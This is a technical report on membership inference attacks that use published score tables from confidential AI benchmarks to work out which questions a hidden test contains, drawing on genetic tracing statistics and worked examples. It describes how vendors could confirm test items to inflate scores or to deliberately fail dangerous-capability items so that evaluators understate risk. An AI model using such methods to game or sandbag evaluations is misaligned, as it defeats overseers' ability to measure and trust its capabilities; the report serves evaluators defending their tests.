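# Membership inference from the published scores of confidential AI tests

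## Confidential tests and what their scores could give away

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. Each question, together with its answer key or marking rule, is an item. A system's pass rate, or score, is the share of items it gets right. Many benchmarks are public, but in a confidential test only the evaluator (a laboratory, an institute or a government agency) may see the items. Outside developers, called vendors, submit their systems for testing, and the evaluator publishes a table with one pass rate per system. Anyone can read that table, including people who want to find out the questions.

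A pass rate is an average over the whole test, but it can still reveal information about individual items. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, describes methods for inferring facts about individuals from published statistics about groups of people. These statistics are answers to counting queries, which are questions of the form "what share of the records has property P?" A pass rate is also the answer to a counting query, with test items as the records and "this system gets it right" as the property, so the mathematics of statistical privacy carries over almost unchanged.

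### Why the questions stay secret and the scores do not

Evaluators keep test items secret mainly so that models can't train on them. *NitiBench+* (2026), a paper presenting a Thai legal benchmark, gives this as the reason for never publishing its leaderboard questions, and keeps another 672 items in reserve in case those leak. It cites GSM1k, a private re-creation of a public arithmetic test, on which several model families did up to 13 percent worse than on the original. This can happen without anyone cheating, because public questions get into training data along with other text from the internet. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

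Some items are also dangerous in themselves. A test of whether a system can help with a biological attack may contain questions that would help an attacker, or at least suggest where to look. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological laboratory skills for AI agents, describes its tasks but withholds the prompt for one about evading the screening of DNA orders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that many leading developers belong to, proposes similar limits for whole datasets. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would restrict private test sets to developers, evaluators and national security bodies, but would have evaluators publish how accurately models answered the questions.

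The case for publishing scores is that other people rely on them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and outside researchers need evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. Independent scores can also correct a developer's own. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 looked about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks its developer had chosen, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which included non-public tests. Secrecy does not explain the whole difference, since the model also lagged on a public hacking benchmark. Still, the published scores from the non-public tests provided more evidence to compare with the developer's account.

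Confidential tests already exist in several forms. CAISI's PortBench measures how well AI models can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, has 120 fully private tasks and another 120 that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls semi-private because testing has exposed them to commercial providers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found the scores hard to interpret because the report gave so little detail.

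### A test of 200 items

This report uses one invented example throughout. A confidential test has 200 items, each of which a system either passes or fails. The evaluator has run 30 systems on the test and published their exact pass rates, all near 50%. The label "own calculation" marks numbers derived from this example.

The size is realistic. SimpleBench, a private test of common-sense reasoning, has 213 questions according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, and CAISI used 35 models for its DeepSeek comparison. The 50% figure is more of a simplification, since leading systems now score above 80% on SimpleBench, but a single answer is hardest to predict at 50%.

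On a 200-question test, each item is worth half a percentage point. If the evaluator had drawn a different 200 questions from the same source, a system's score would typically have moved by about 3.5 points through luck alone (own calculation). One item's effect on a score is therefore about a seventh of the ordinary noise. A reader can do almost nothing with one score, but with 30 scores can add up 30 such effects. The reader will usually also know the length of the test, because the STREAM standard asks evaluators to state it, and can convert a pass rate of 49.5% into 99 items passed.

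### Membership, reconstruction and general facts

In this report, membership inference means using published results to decide whether a particular item is in a confidential test. The attacker already has the item, called a candidate item, and suspects that the evaluator used it. In machine learning, the term usually means deciding whether an example was in a model's training data, as the attacks in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) try to do. Here the hidden dataset is the test, and the attacker works from the published table of scores instead of a trained model.

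Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, describe such attacks as games, and their version adapts easily to a confidential test. The evaluator draws 200 items from a large pool to make the test and publishes the 30 scores. A referee then flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a candidate item from the test or from the rest of the pool. The attacker sees the candidate and the scores, and guesses where the candidate came from. An attacker who ignores the scores will be right half the time, so any success rate above that measures how much the scores gave away.

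Reconstruction is far more ambitious than membership inference because it means recovering most of the hidden data at once. A table of percentages contains no text, so it cannot reveal the wording of an unseen question. At most, an attacker could hope to pick out the 200 test items from a pool they already have, but our table contains too little information for a reader to do this. Each score takes one of 201 values, so 30 scores carry at most about 230 bits. Identifying 200 items in a pool of 10,000 takes about 1,400 bits, and even naming 200 items of which half are correct takes more than 400 (own calculation). Learning whether one candidate is in the test takes only one bit, so this limit does not rule out membership inference. Dwork and colleagues also note that membership attacks work in some settings where reconstruction is provably impossible. The limit rises with the number of scores,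 so it is less restrictive for a vendor who can obtain new ones.

An outsider may also want to learn general facts about a test, such as the share of questions on virology. Suppose that systems with specialist training in virology do unusually well, and a reader concludes that a third of the test is virology. Replacing any single question wouldn't change that conclusion, so the reader can infer almost nothing from it about whether a given question is in the test. Dwork and colleagues call this kind of learning "the attack that isn't", because people publish statistics to share facts about a whole population. An evaluator might still want to hide such facts. The Frontier Model Forum would normally name the broad field of a biology test in public, but accepts that some groups may wish to keep the narrower sub-field private.

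### Three attackers

The reader submits nothing, but has the published table and some candidate items, perhaps from an old collection of exam questions that they think the evaluator drew on. Most of the 30 tested systems are on sale or free to download, so the reader can run many of them and find out which pass a given candidate item. Without those results, the table would be of little use for membership inference.

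But the system available to the public may differ from the one the evaluator tested. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights, as anyone could, but it measured the capabilities of three American models on versions the public cannot get, with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public version of such a model might refuse a hazardous candidate item that the tested version answered, and the reader would then wrongly record a failure for the tested version.

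The vendor can do everything the reader can and can also submit systems repeatedly. It has the exact version of each system it submitted and can run it on any candidate as often as it likes, though it has only public access to its competitors' systems. More importantly, it controls how its submissions answer, and could enter one that is deliberately wrong on a single question. Evaluators limit these opportunities. NIST, the US standards agency, accepts one entry every four months in its main face recognition tests, and ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* policy warns providers not to expect rounds of optimisation based on its feedback. A vendor may also see the questions directly if the evaluator has to send them to the vendor's own servers, a problem that Trask and colleagues tackled for the private prompts of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. That leak is separate, and for now we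 assume that information about the questions gets out only through the scores.

The insider already knows most of the items, perhaps from writing or reviewing them. Whether they can run the tested systems depends on their position. A member of the evaluator's staff may have the same access as the testing team, while a freelance question-writer has only the access available to the public.

If the insider has 199 of the 200 items and access to the systems as tested, they can work out each system's result on the missing item by subtraction. Suppose a system passes 98 of the 199 known items. If its published score is 49.5%, or 99 out of 200, it passed the missing item, and if its score is 49.0%, it failed. Repeating this for thirty systems gives the missing item's complete record of passes and failures, and the insider can discard every candidate with a different record. This assumes that each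 system gives the same answer every time, but many don't. Two candidates can also share a record when the systems resemble one another. Even so, one unprotected table of scores can come close to identifying the item.

Few real attackers would know exactly 199 of 200 items. Privacy researchers still take such an attacker seriously because a guarantee that holds against it also holds against anyone who knows less. Differential privacy is one such guarantee. It limits how much any one record can change the probability of any published result and, as Dwork and colleagues explain, protects a record even from someone who knows all the others.

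### What a confirmed item is worth

A vendor can benefit from learning only that questions it already has are in the test. Suppose it confirms 20 questions in a 200-question test. Its system would have failed 10 of them, and the vendor trains it to pass all 20. The pass rate rises by five percentage points (own calculation), more than it would typically vary by chance with the choice of questions, but the system is no better at anything else.

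A vendor can also make a system behave differently on test items the system recognises. McCaslin and colleagues mention that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars. Similarly, a vendor may want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because a high one could delay a release or oblige it to add safeguards. Training a system to fail 20 known questions would be no harder than training it to pass them, and the result would be worse, because the evaluator would then understate a real danger.

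Confirming which questions are in a test also reveals the evaluator's judgement. Someone with a pool of 10,000 biology questions does not know which of them matter. If they learn that the evaluator chose a particular question, they have reason to think that the step it describes is a real obstacle, or at least that experts think so. The Frontier Model Forum would share fully specified threat models, which detail who might do what harm and how, only within trusted networks. A list of confirmed questions would roughly outline such a model, even if every question was already public.

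### How to score an attack

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of test items that it calls members, and its false-positive rate is the share of outside items that it calls members. The attack's advantage, a measure introduced in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), is the first rate minus the second. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right.

Suppose an attacker tries 100 candidates, of which 50 are in the test and 50 are not. It flags 30 of the members and 10 of the non-members. Its true-positive rate is 60% and its false-positive rate is 20%, so its advantage, the difference between the two, is 0.4. The attacker is right about 30 members and 40 non-members, so its accuracy is 70%, and doubling 0.7 and subtracting 1 also gives 0.4.

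Testing an attack on equal numbers of members and outsiders makes it look more reliable than it would be when members are rare. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) warns that advantage alone is an unreliable measure of leakage and proposes also measuring the share of flagged items that really are members, which depends on how common members are. On a pool of 10,000 questions that includes all 200 test items, the same attack would flag 120 members and 1,960 outsiders, so fewer than 6% of the flagged questions would be members (own calculation).

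A more cautious attack might catch only 10% of members but wrongly flag one outsider in a thousand. Its advantage is about 0.1, a quarter of the first attack's. On the same pool it flags 20 members and about 10 outsiders, so about two thirds of the questions it flags are test items (own calculation). A vendor choosing questions to train on might still prefer the first attack's list, which holds 120 of the 200 test items, if it can accept training on nearly 2,000 useless questions as well. Someone who wants to know what the evaluator considers revealing would much prefer the second, shorter list.

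## How averages reveal a single member: the tracing test

A tracing test is a membership inference that checks whether published averages lean towards a candidate's own results. The idea comes from human genetics. Studies of a disease record people's DNA at hundreds of thousands of markers, places in the genome where people carry different variants. Many published only how common each variant was among their patients, partly to conceal the individuals. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008) that anyone who already has a person's DNA record can use such averages to work out whether that person is in the group.

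### One person in a pool of DNA

Homer and colleagues began with the forensic problem of deciding whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample that many people have left behind. They made eight mixtures of DNA from people whose records they had, with two to more than 200 people in each. They then used commercial chips to measure how common each variant was in each mixture, at up to about 500,000 markers.

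At each marker, the test compares three numbers: the variant's share in the person (0, 50 or 100%, because people carry two copies of each marker), its share in the mixture, and its share in a reference population of similar ancestry. Suppose the share is 30% in the reference population and 31% in the mixture, and the person has two copies of the variant. The person is then 70 points away from the reference population but only 69 from the mixture, so this marker counts one point towards membership. A difference of one point could easily be chance. But a person who is in the mixture moves its share slightly towards their own at every marker, and these shifts add up over thousands of markers.

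In the six mixtures of more than 40 people, the method found every contributor and wrongly flagged nobody. In the two hardest mixtures, a group of 41 or 47 people supplied 5% of the DNA, or a little over 0.1% each (own calculation). The paper gives this share as below 0.1% in the abstract but between 0.15% and 0.25% in the results. In simulations, 50,000 markers were enough to detect someone whose DNA made up a thousandth of the mixture. The US National Institutes of Health responded by restricting access to such statistics.

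### From people to test items

The method carries over to a confidential test once each genetic term has a counterpart.

| Genetics | Confidential test |
|---|---|
| Person | Item |
| Genetic marker | Tested system |
| The person's variant at a marker | Whether the system passes the item |
| Variant's frequency in the pool | Published pass rate |
| Variant's frequency in the reference population | Expected pass rate |

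Just as a person's DNA record is a long row of variants, a test item's record is a row of passes and fails across the 30 systems. The evaluator averages the rows of 200 items and publishes the result. The attacker runs a candidate item on the same systems to get its row, then checks whether the published averages are shifted toward it.

The attacker judges whether a system's published score is high or low by comparing it with the system's expected pass rate. This is the share of items the system would get right across the whole source from which the evaluator drew the test. The attacker estimates it from a reference pool of items from the same source that are not in the test.

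Homer and colleagues had about 2,000 markers for every person in their largest mixtures, whereas our table has 30 systems for 200 items, or about one system for every seven items.

### Deriving the test

Let xⱼ be the candidate's result on system j, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let qⱼ be that system's published pass rate and pⱼ its expected pass rate. The tracing test multiplies two differences for each system and adds up the products:

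T = Σ (xⱼ − pⱼ)(qⱼ − pⱼ)

A term is positive when the candidate's result and the published score lie on the same side of the expected rate. If the expected rate is 50% and the evaluator publishes 53%, a candidate that the system passes adds 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 to T, and one that it fails subtracts the same amount. When the expected rate is 50%, each term is half the distance that Homer and colleagues would have calculated.

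If the candidate is not a member, its results are unrelated to the published scores. The two deviate from their expected values in the same direction about as often as in opposite directions, so T averages zero, but it still varies by chance. With expected rates of 50%, xⱼ − pⱼ is plus or minus one half. A published score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which for 200 items is the 3.5 points of ordinary noise from the previous section. The product of the two deviations therefore has a standard deviation of 1/(4√n). Independent variations partly cancel, so over m independent systems the standard deviation of T grows only to √m/(4√n).

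A member is one of the n items in the average, so it shifts every published score by (xⱼ − pⱼ)/n towards its own result. On our test, that shift is a quarter of a percentage point. T multiplies the shift by xⱼ − pⱼ again, which gives ½ × ½ ÷ n, or 1/(4n), whether the system passed or failed. These contributions are all positive, so over m systems they add up to m/(4n).

Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives the size of the gap between members and non-members:

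m/(4n) ÷ √m/(4√n) = √(m/n)

If the systems share some other expected rate p, p(1 − p) replaces the quarter in both quantities and cancels in the same way.

### Thirty systems against 200 items

With m = 30 and n = 200, members score on average 0.39 standard deviations higher than non-members, so the two groups' scores largely overlap. An attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% flags only candidates scoring more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which catches about 10% of members (own calculation).

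The attack's advantage at that threshold is about 0.05. A lower threshold would raise it to 0.15 at most, in which case the attack would classify about 58% of questions correctly in a set with equal numbers of members and non-members. On a pool of 10,000 questions that includes all 200 test items, the 5% threshold would flag about 21 test items and 490 others. About 4% of the flagged questions would be test items, compared with 2% if the attacker picked at random (all own calculations).

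To catch 80% of members at the same false-positive rate, the attacker needs a gap of about 2.49 standard deviations. Squaring that gives 6.2 independent systems per item, or about 1,240 systems for 200 items. An attacker who tolerates only one false positive in a thousand needs about 3,100 systems (own calculation).

Visscher and Hill derived this rule for genetics in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* (2009). They found that power depends on the number of independent markers divided by the number of people. This ratio has to be about 6 to catch 80% of members with a 5% false positive rate, as we do here. Catching 99% of members with a false positive rate of one in a million requires a ratio of about 50, or 10,000 systems on our test.

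They also tested the rule by simulation with 50,000 markers. When they knew the population's frequencies exactly, they identified essentially every member of a group of 1,000, but only 71% of the members of a group of 10,000. Since the human genome has only about 50,000 independent markers, the attack stops working once a study is large enough. Bacanu (2017), in *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies*, later argued that modern studies could share summary data with little risk to their participants. An evaluator can use the same rule, because doubling the number of items protects each one as much as halving the number of published systems.

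### The most powerful test

*Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool* (Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues, 2009) analysed how powerful methods such as T can be. It treats membership as a choice between two hypotheses. If the candidate is a member, it is a random draw from the 200 test items, so system j passes it with probability qⱼ. If it is not, it is a random draw from the wider source, and the probability is pⱼ. The likelihood-ratio test divides the probability of the candidate's whole row under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem, guarantees that no other test catches more members at the same false-positive rate.

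When published and expected rates are close, the logarithm of this ratio is nearly T with each term divided by pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). At rates near 50%, this divisor is nearly the same for every system, so T is close to the best possible test. If the systems are independent, the 10% figure is therefore roughly a ceiling for a reader who has the table, the candidate's row and the expected rates. It isn't a ceiling for the insider of the previous section, who knows the other 199 items and can subtract them.

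*Genomic Privacy and the Limits of Individual Detection in a Pool* (2012), a talk on the same analysis, describes a tool called SecureGenome that uses the ceiling to choose which markers a study can safely publish. An evaluator could make the same calculation before adding systems to a table.

The ceiling is an average over items, and some items are easier to trace than others. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, worked out the best attack on one particular record. They found that a record's exposure depends on how far it lies from the average record. For a test item, the squared gap between the member and non-member cases is

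(1/n) Σ (xⱼ − pⱼ)² / (pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

At expected rates of 50%, every term in the sum equals 1, so all items are equally exposed. If each of the 30 systems instead has an expected rate of 90%, a pass contributes only 0.11 and a fail contributes 9. For an item that all 30 systems pass, the gap is 0.13 standard deviations, and the attack detects it about 6% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. For an item that ten of them fail, the gap is 0.68, and the attack detects it about 17% of the time (own calculation). The most exposed items are therefore the hardest questions on a test where most systems score well, and the easiest questions on a test where most score poorly.

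### False positives when the assumptions fail

The argument so far assumes that the attacker can set a threshold with a known false-positive rate. Homer and colleagues had not really checked this, because everyone they tested was in either the mixture or the reference group. In *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, the statistical geneticist Bruce Weir pointed out that a person may be in the test sample, in the reference sample or in neither.

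In *Needles in the Haystack*, Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009) tested the third group. They took the DNA records of 2,287 women from a breast cancer study, formed two pools of just over 1,000 each, and kept 200 women out of both. Homer's method flagged 69% of those 200 women at a threshold that should have flagged 5%.

Part of the problem was that neighbouring markers tend to be inherited together, so 480,000 markers contain much less evidence than 480,000 independent ones would. Using only 50,000 markers, spread across the genome, lowered the false-positive rate to 21%, while the method still identified 96% of members. The same problem arises when AI systems tend to pass and fail the same items, which the next section covers.

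The people being tested, the pool and the reference sample also have to come from the same population. Braun and colleagues tried 90 Americans of European descent from a different project, who seemed a good match for the women in the study. With all the markers, the method wrongly flagged about 95% of them as members, along with all 90 Yoruba people tested from West Africa.

An attacker on a confidential test can easily make this mistake. Suppose the reference pool comes from an old exam that is slightly easier than the evaluator's source, so the attacker expects each system to score 55% when the true figure is 50%. All 30 published scores then look about five points low. Any candidate that most systems fail seems to match these low scores, whether or not it is in the test, so a match mostly shows that the candidate is hard. The threshold that should flag 5% of non-members from the evaluator's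 source now flags about 31% of them, along with 39% of members (own calculation).

Members still score higher than non-members in that example, as they did among the women in the study. Braun and colleagues found that the two groups' scores separated clearly, but that the cutoff between them was hard to choose. They tried setting it with the 90 Americans from the other project, but still misclassified half of the 200 women. They calculated that even at the improved rates of 96% and 21%, someone would need to be 66% sure of membership beforehand for a positive result to make them 90% sure.

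Relatives cause a different kind of false positive. Visscher and Hill calculated that if a person's brother or sister is in the sample, the person shows half the shift of a real member. A reworded copy of a test question is like a relative. If 24 of the 30 systems give the same result on both versions, the copy shows 60% of the original's shift (own calculation). A positive result may therefore mean only that the test contains a similar question, but an attacker doesn't need the exact wording to get one. The signal falls by the same amount if the attacker has the exact question but the public versions of six systems answer it differently from the versions that the evaluator tested.

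### What the reference pool is for

The published table does not contain the expected pass rates, so the attacker has to estimate them by running every reference item on every system. With 200 reference items and 30 systems, that means 6,000 runs, which take little compute for short questions but a lot for tasks that take an AI agent hours.

The estimates of each system's expected rate have to be accurate because a member moves each score by only a quarter of a point. With ten reference items, they are typically off by about 16 points. Visscher and Hill found that a reference pool of r items multiplies m/n by r/(n + r), so a pool as large as the test halves m/n. The table below applies their factor to our test at a false-positive rate of 5% (own calculation).

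| Reference items | Typical error in an expected pass rate | Members caught with 30 systems | Systems needed to catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 6% | 26,000 |
| 50 | 7 points | 7% | 6,200 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 9% | 2,470 |
| 2,000 | 1 point | 10% | 1,360 |
| Unlimited | none | 10% | 1,240 |

The pool makes little difference to a reader with 30 scores, because the attack is weak anyway, but it could determine whether the attack works for someone who somehow collected thousands. Making the pool much larger than the test helps little, because the chance selection of the evaluator's 200 items then becomes the larger source of error.

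Estimating the expected rate from a pool can also bias the test. The rate appears in both brackets of T, and if the attacker uses the same estimate in both, its error is squared. The squared error is always positive, so non-members score above zero on average. With 200 reference items, this bias is as large as the shift a real member produces (own calculation).

Visscher and Hill avoid the bias by estimating each expected rate from the test and reference averages combined. In their simulation of a group of 1,000 people and a reference sample of 100, this method wrongly flagged about 6% of non-members, while Homer's flagged 99%. Braun and colleagues explain that a larger sample resembles the population more closely, so almost any non-member is closer to a large group than to a small reference sample.

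### Distorted scores and a single reference item

Instead of publishing exact pass rates, as assumed so far, the evaluator could round them, add random noise or distort them in some way that the attacker doesn't know. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015) presents a single attack that works against any distortion that leaves the scores roughly accurate. The attack needs only one reference item.

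Their attack counts a pass as +1 and a fail as −1, and puts the published scores on the same scale, so that 50% becomes 0. For each system, it multiplies the candidate's result by the published score, then adds up the products. It does the same for the reference item. If the candidate's total exceeds the reference item's by more than √(8m ln(1/δ)), where δ is the false-positive rate the attacker will accept, the attack classifies the candidate as a member.

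The theorem requires on the order of n² log(1/δ) published scores. The attack then flags a non-member with probability at most δ, and flags at least one of the n members with probability at least 1 − δ. In the version in Dwork and colleagues' survey, this guarantee holds even if the scores are wrong by an average of 25 percentage points.

The survey helps to explain why n² scores are enough with a thought experiment in which a system starts by passing every item and its passes become fails one at a time. Even a badly distorted score has to fall from the upper part of the scale to the lower part, so each change lowers it by about 1/n on average. Over m systems, a member therefore gains about m/n, while chance contributes about √m. The gain exceeds the contribution from chance only when m is greater than n².

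With exact scores and a good reference pool, the attacker needs only about n systems, because the gain is the same but the luck is much smaller. Most of a published score reflects the system's strength rather than the particular items in the test. An attacker with a pool can subtract that part, leaving a deviation of about 1/√n, so luck contributes √(m/n) instead of √m. With only one reference item, the attacker cannot subtract it, and each system's strength magnifies the random differences between the candidate and the reference item.

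For our test, n² is 40,000, before any constant factors. With 30 systems whose published scores all lie within five points of 50%, the attack would never flag anything, because the threshold at a 5% false-positive rate is about 27 and the candidate's total can exceed the reference item's by at most 6 (own calculation).

The theorem guarantees detection of only one member because an evaluator could score each system on a small random subset of the items. Those scores would still be roughly right, but the omitted items would not affect them. If the published scores depend only on the exact pass rates, as they do with rounding or added noise, the evaluator cannot leave items out, and the same number of scores lets the attacker detect any given member with probability at least 1 − δ.

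The theorem also requires the expected rates to be uncertain and well spread out. If the evaluator already knew them, it could publish them instead of the test results, and the table would reveal nothing about the items. Our example comes close to this case, because an evaluator that allowed errors of five points could publish "50%" for all 30 systems. That would fully protect every item, but nobody could use the table to compare the systems.

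Real evaluators are likely to fall between exact scores and very distorted ones. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, give a condition that covers the whole range, which they prove for normally distributed data. Membership inference is possible only if the number of systems is at least on the order of

n + n²ρ² + n²/r

The first term comes from chance in which items are in the test, and the last from the limited reference pool. In the middle term, ρ is the size of the error the evaluator adds to each score, divided by the standard deviation of a single result, which is 50 points at a pass rate of 50%. For our test, the first term is 200. Rounding scores to whole percentages adds only about 2, so it gives almost no protection. Random noise of 3.5 points adds 200, which doubles the number of systems an attacker needs, and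 noise of 10 points adds 1,600 (own calculation).

This condition assumes that the attacker knows how strongly results on different systems are correlated. Haghifam and colleagues show that if the attacker has to learn this from the reference pool, the pool may need to be much larger than the test. With 10 points of noise, a pool of about 25 items would be enough for an attacker who has just enough systems and knows the correlations. If the attacker didn't know them, the pool would need about 1,800 items, again before constant factors (own calculation).

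## What a table of AI scores gives away

On our table, the tracing test identifies about 10% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. That figure assumes that the 30 systems are independent and that each gives the same answer on every run. Real AI systems break both assumptions, which usually weakens the attack. But many evaluators publish more than one score per system, or revise a test and publish again, and either practice can make the attack much stronger.

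### Systems that fail together

The same questions tend to be hard for different AI systems. If the evaluator's 200 items happen to be slightly harder than average for their source, nearly all 30 scores fall below their expected rates, and hard candidates look like members, as they did with the mismatched reference pool. The attacker then counts up to 30 scores as separate evidence of membership, even though the same chance selection of items lowered them all.

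Let r be the correlation between two systems' results across items. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the systems always pass and fail together. Correlation doesn't change the amount a member adds to T, but it increases the variation by chance. T multiplies the candidate's results by the deviations in the published scores, and both are correlated between systems, so r enters twice and appears as r². If every pair of systems has the same correlation, m systems do the work of

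m / (1 + (m − 1)r²)

independent ones. At r = 0.4, our 30 systems count as about 5. The gap between members and non-members falls from 0.39 standard deviations to 0.16, and the attack catches about 7% of members instead of 10%. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r², which is 6.25 here (own calculation).

An attacker who overlooks the correlation between systems also sets the wrong threshold. A threshold chosen to flag 5% of non-members if the systems were independent flags roughly one in six at r = 0.4 (own calculation). In Braun and colleagues' study, correlation between neighbouring genetic markers caused false positives in the same way.

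### How alike the systems are

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. On two similar datasets, the average correlations were 0.35 and 0.33. The title's "two effective votes" come from a formula that uses r instead of r², because correlation enters only once when models vote on an answer. For a tracing test, the same nine models would count as about four independent models (own calculation).

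*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of AI judges to check product data and found an average error correlation of 0.36. The correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so a table with many versions of one developer's model holds less evidence than its length suggests.

A larger dataset suggests a slightly higher correlation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models and finds that, as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks, the difference between two models' results on a question varies about as much as one model's result does. For two models of similar accuracy, that implies a correlation of about 0.5. Our 30 systems would count as 3.6 independent systems at a correlation of 0.5 and as 7.2 at 0.33 (own calculation).

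Other measurements are harder to convert into r. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between 15 small models in the size of their errors on numerical estimates, averaged over repeated attempts. Averaging removes random variation between attempts, so these correlations are higher than single attempts would give. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. A pass rate doesn't distinguish one wrong answer from another, so this 60% is not a value of r.

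Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which matters for a table of leading systems. They also found that some apparently unrelated systems were near-copies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so an attacker who includes both learns almost nothing from the second.

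### An attacker who knows the correlations

Much of the loss comes from using a simple test on correlated data. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested 20 models on six benchmarks and found that their performance varied largely along a single axis of item difficulty. An attacker who knows this can subtract the effect of difficulty. The attacker then looks for systems that do better on the candidate than its general difficulty would predict, rather than systems that pass it, and checks whether their published scores are high relative to other systems' scores.

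Suppose three otherwise weak systems pass a candidate that most systems fail. In the simple test, the candidate looks like a member whenever the evaluator's draw was hard. The better test checks whether those three systems scored a little higher than expected compared with the other 27, and a hard draw has little effect on that comparison. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) describes a similar step in genetics, where later researchers extended Homer and colleagues' attack by using correlations within the genome.

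The general method starts from the covariance matrix, a grid of numbers showing how much each system's results vary across items and how much each pair of systems varies together. Any such matrix can be split into uncorrelated patterns of passes and fails. One pattern might be general difficulty, and another might separate items that one developer's systems pass from items that its rivals' systems pass. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how much the items vary along that pattern.

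At r = 0.4, general difficulty has an eigenvalue 12.6 times that of an independent system, and it accounts for about 94% of the chance variation in T (own calculation). In the general theory, the proof in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) also uses the largest eigenvalue to limit how widely a tracing score can spread. The better test divides each pattern by its eigenvalue, so general difficulty counts no more than any other pattern. If the systems always gave the same answers, this would restore the full 30.

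The better test would also avoid most of the false positives caused by a badly matched reference pool. In the earlier example, the pool was five points too easy for every system. With a correlation of 0.4, that error would make the simple test flag nearly 30% of non-members at a threshold meant to flag 5%. The better test would flag about 7%, because an error that affects all the systems alike looks like general difficulty (own calculation).

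The attacker first has to estimate the correlations between systems, and 30 systems form 435 pairs. By estimating them from a reference pool, the attacker loses a share of the effective systems roughly equal to the number of systems divided by the number of reference items. For 30 systems, the loss is 15% with 200 reference items and 60% with 50 (own calculation).

Public data could replace some of that work. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to individual items from public benchmarks. The archive helps only with systems it covers and items like the evaluator's. It would be easier to judge which systems are alike from ordinary conversation, but that method looks weak. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman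 and Markou (2026) measured how similarly 38 models wrote in response to 100 open-ended prompts. Their measure predicted which pairs would share wrong answers on ten benchmarks, but the correlation averaged only about 0.2 in magnitude after they controlled for accuracy and meaning.

### Answers that change from run to run

Most AI systems choose their words partly at random, so they can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. *MARO* (2026), a paper on question answering over Korean policy reports, cites evidence that this happens even under settings meant to prevent it. The record an attacker collects for a candidate may therefore differ from the one used in the published average.

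Let w be the variance of a single result across repeated runs on the same item. Wang found that a simple statistical model fits many benchmarks well. At a 50% pass rate, a system in this model nearly always passes some items, nearly always fails others and is unpredictable on the rest. In this model, w is half of the total variance of a result (own calculation).

An attacker can run the candidate many times and average away the luck on that side. The luck in the evaluator's run remains in the published score. For the best test, the effective number of systems then becomes

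Σ λₖ / (λₖ + w)

where λₖ is now the eigenvalue of pattern k in the systems' long-run pass rates on each item. In words, each pattern counts as a fraction of one independent system. The fraction is the share of the variation along that pattern that comes from real differences between items, with the rest coming from the luck of the run. A pattern that stands well clear of the luck counts as nearly one system, and a pattern that the luck swamps counts as nearly none.

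With r = 0.4 and w at half the total variance, general difficulty counts as 0.96 of a system. Each of the other 29 patterns counts as only a sixth of a system, because little except luck is left once the attacker has subtracted difficulty. Together they add up to 5.8 systems. The simple test does even worse, at 1.5. If the attacker knows the correlations but runs the candidate only once, each fraction in the sum is squared and the total falls to 1.7 (own calculation).

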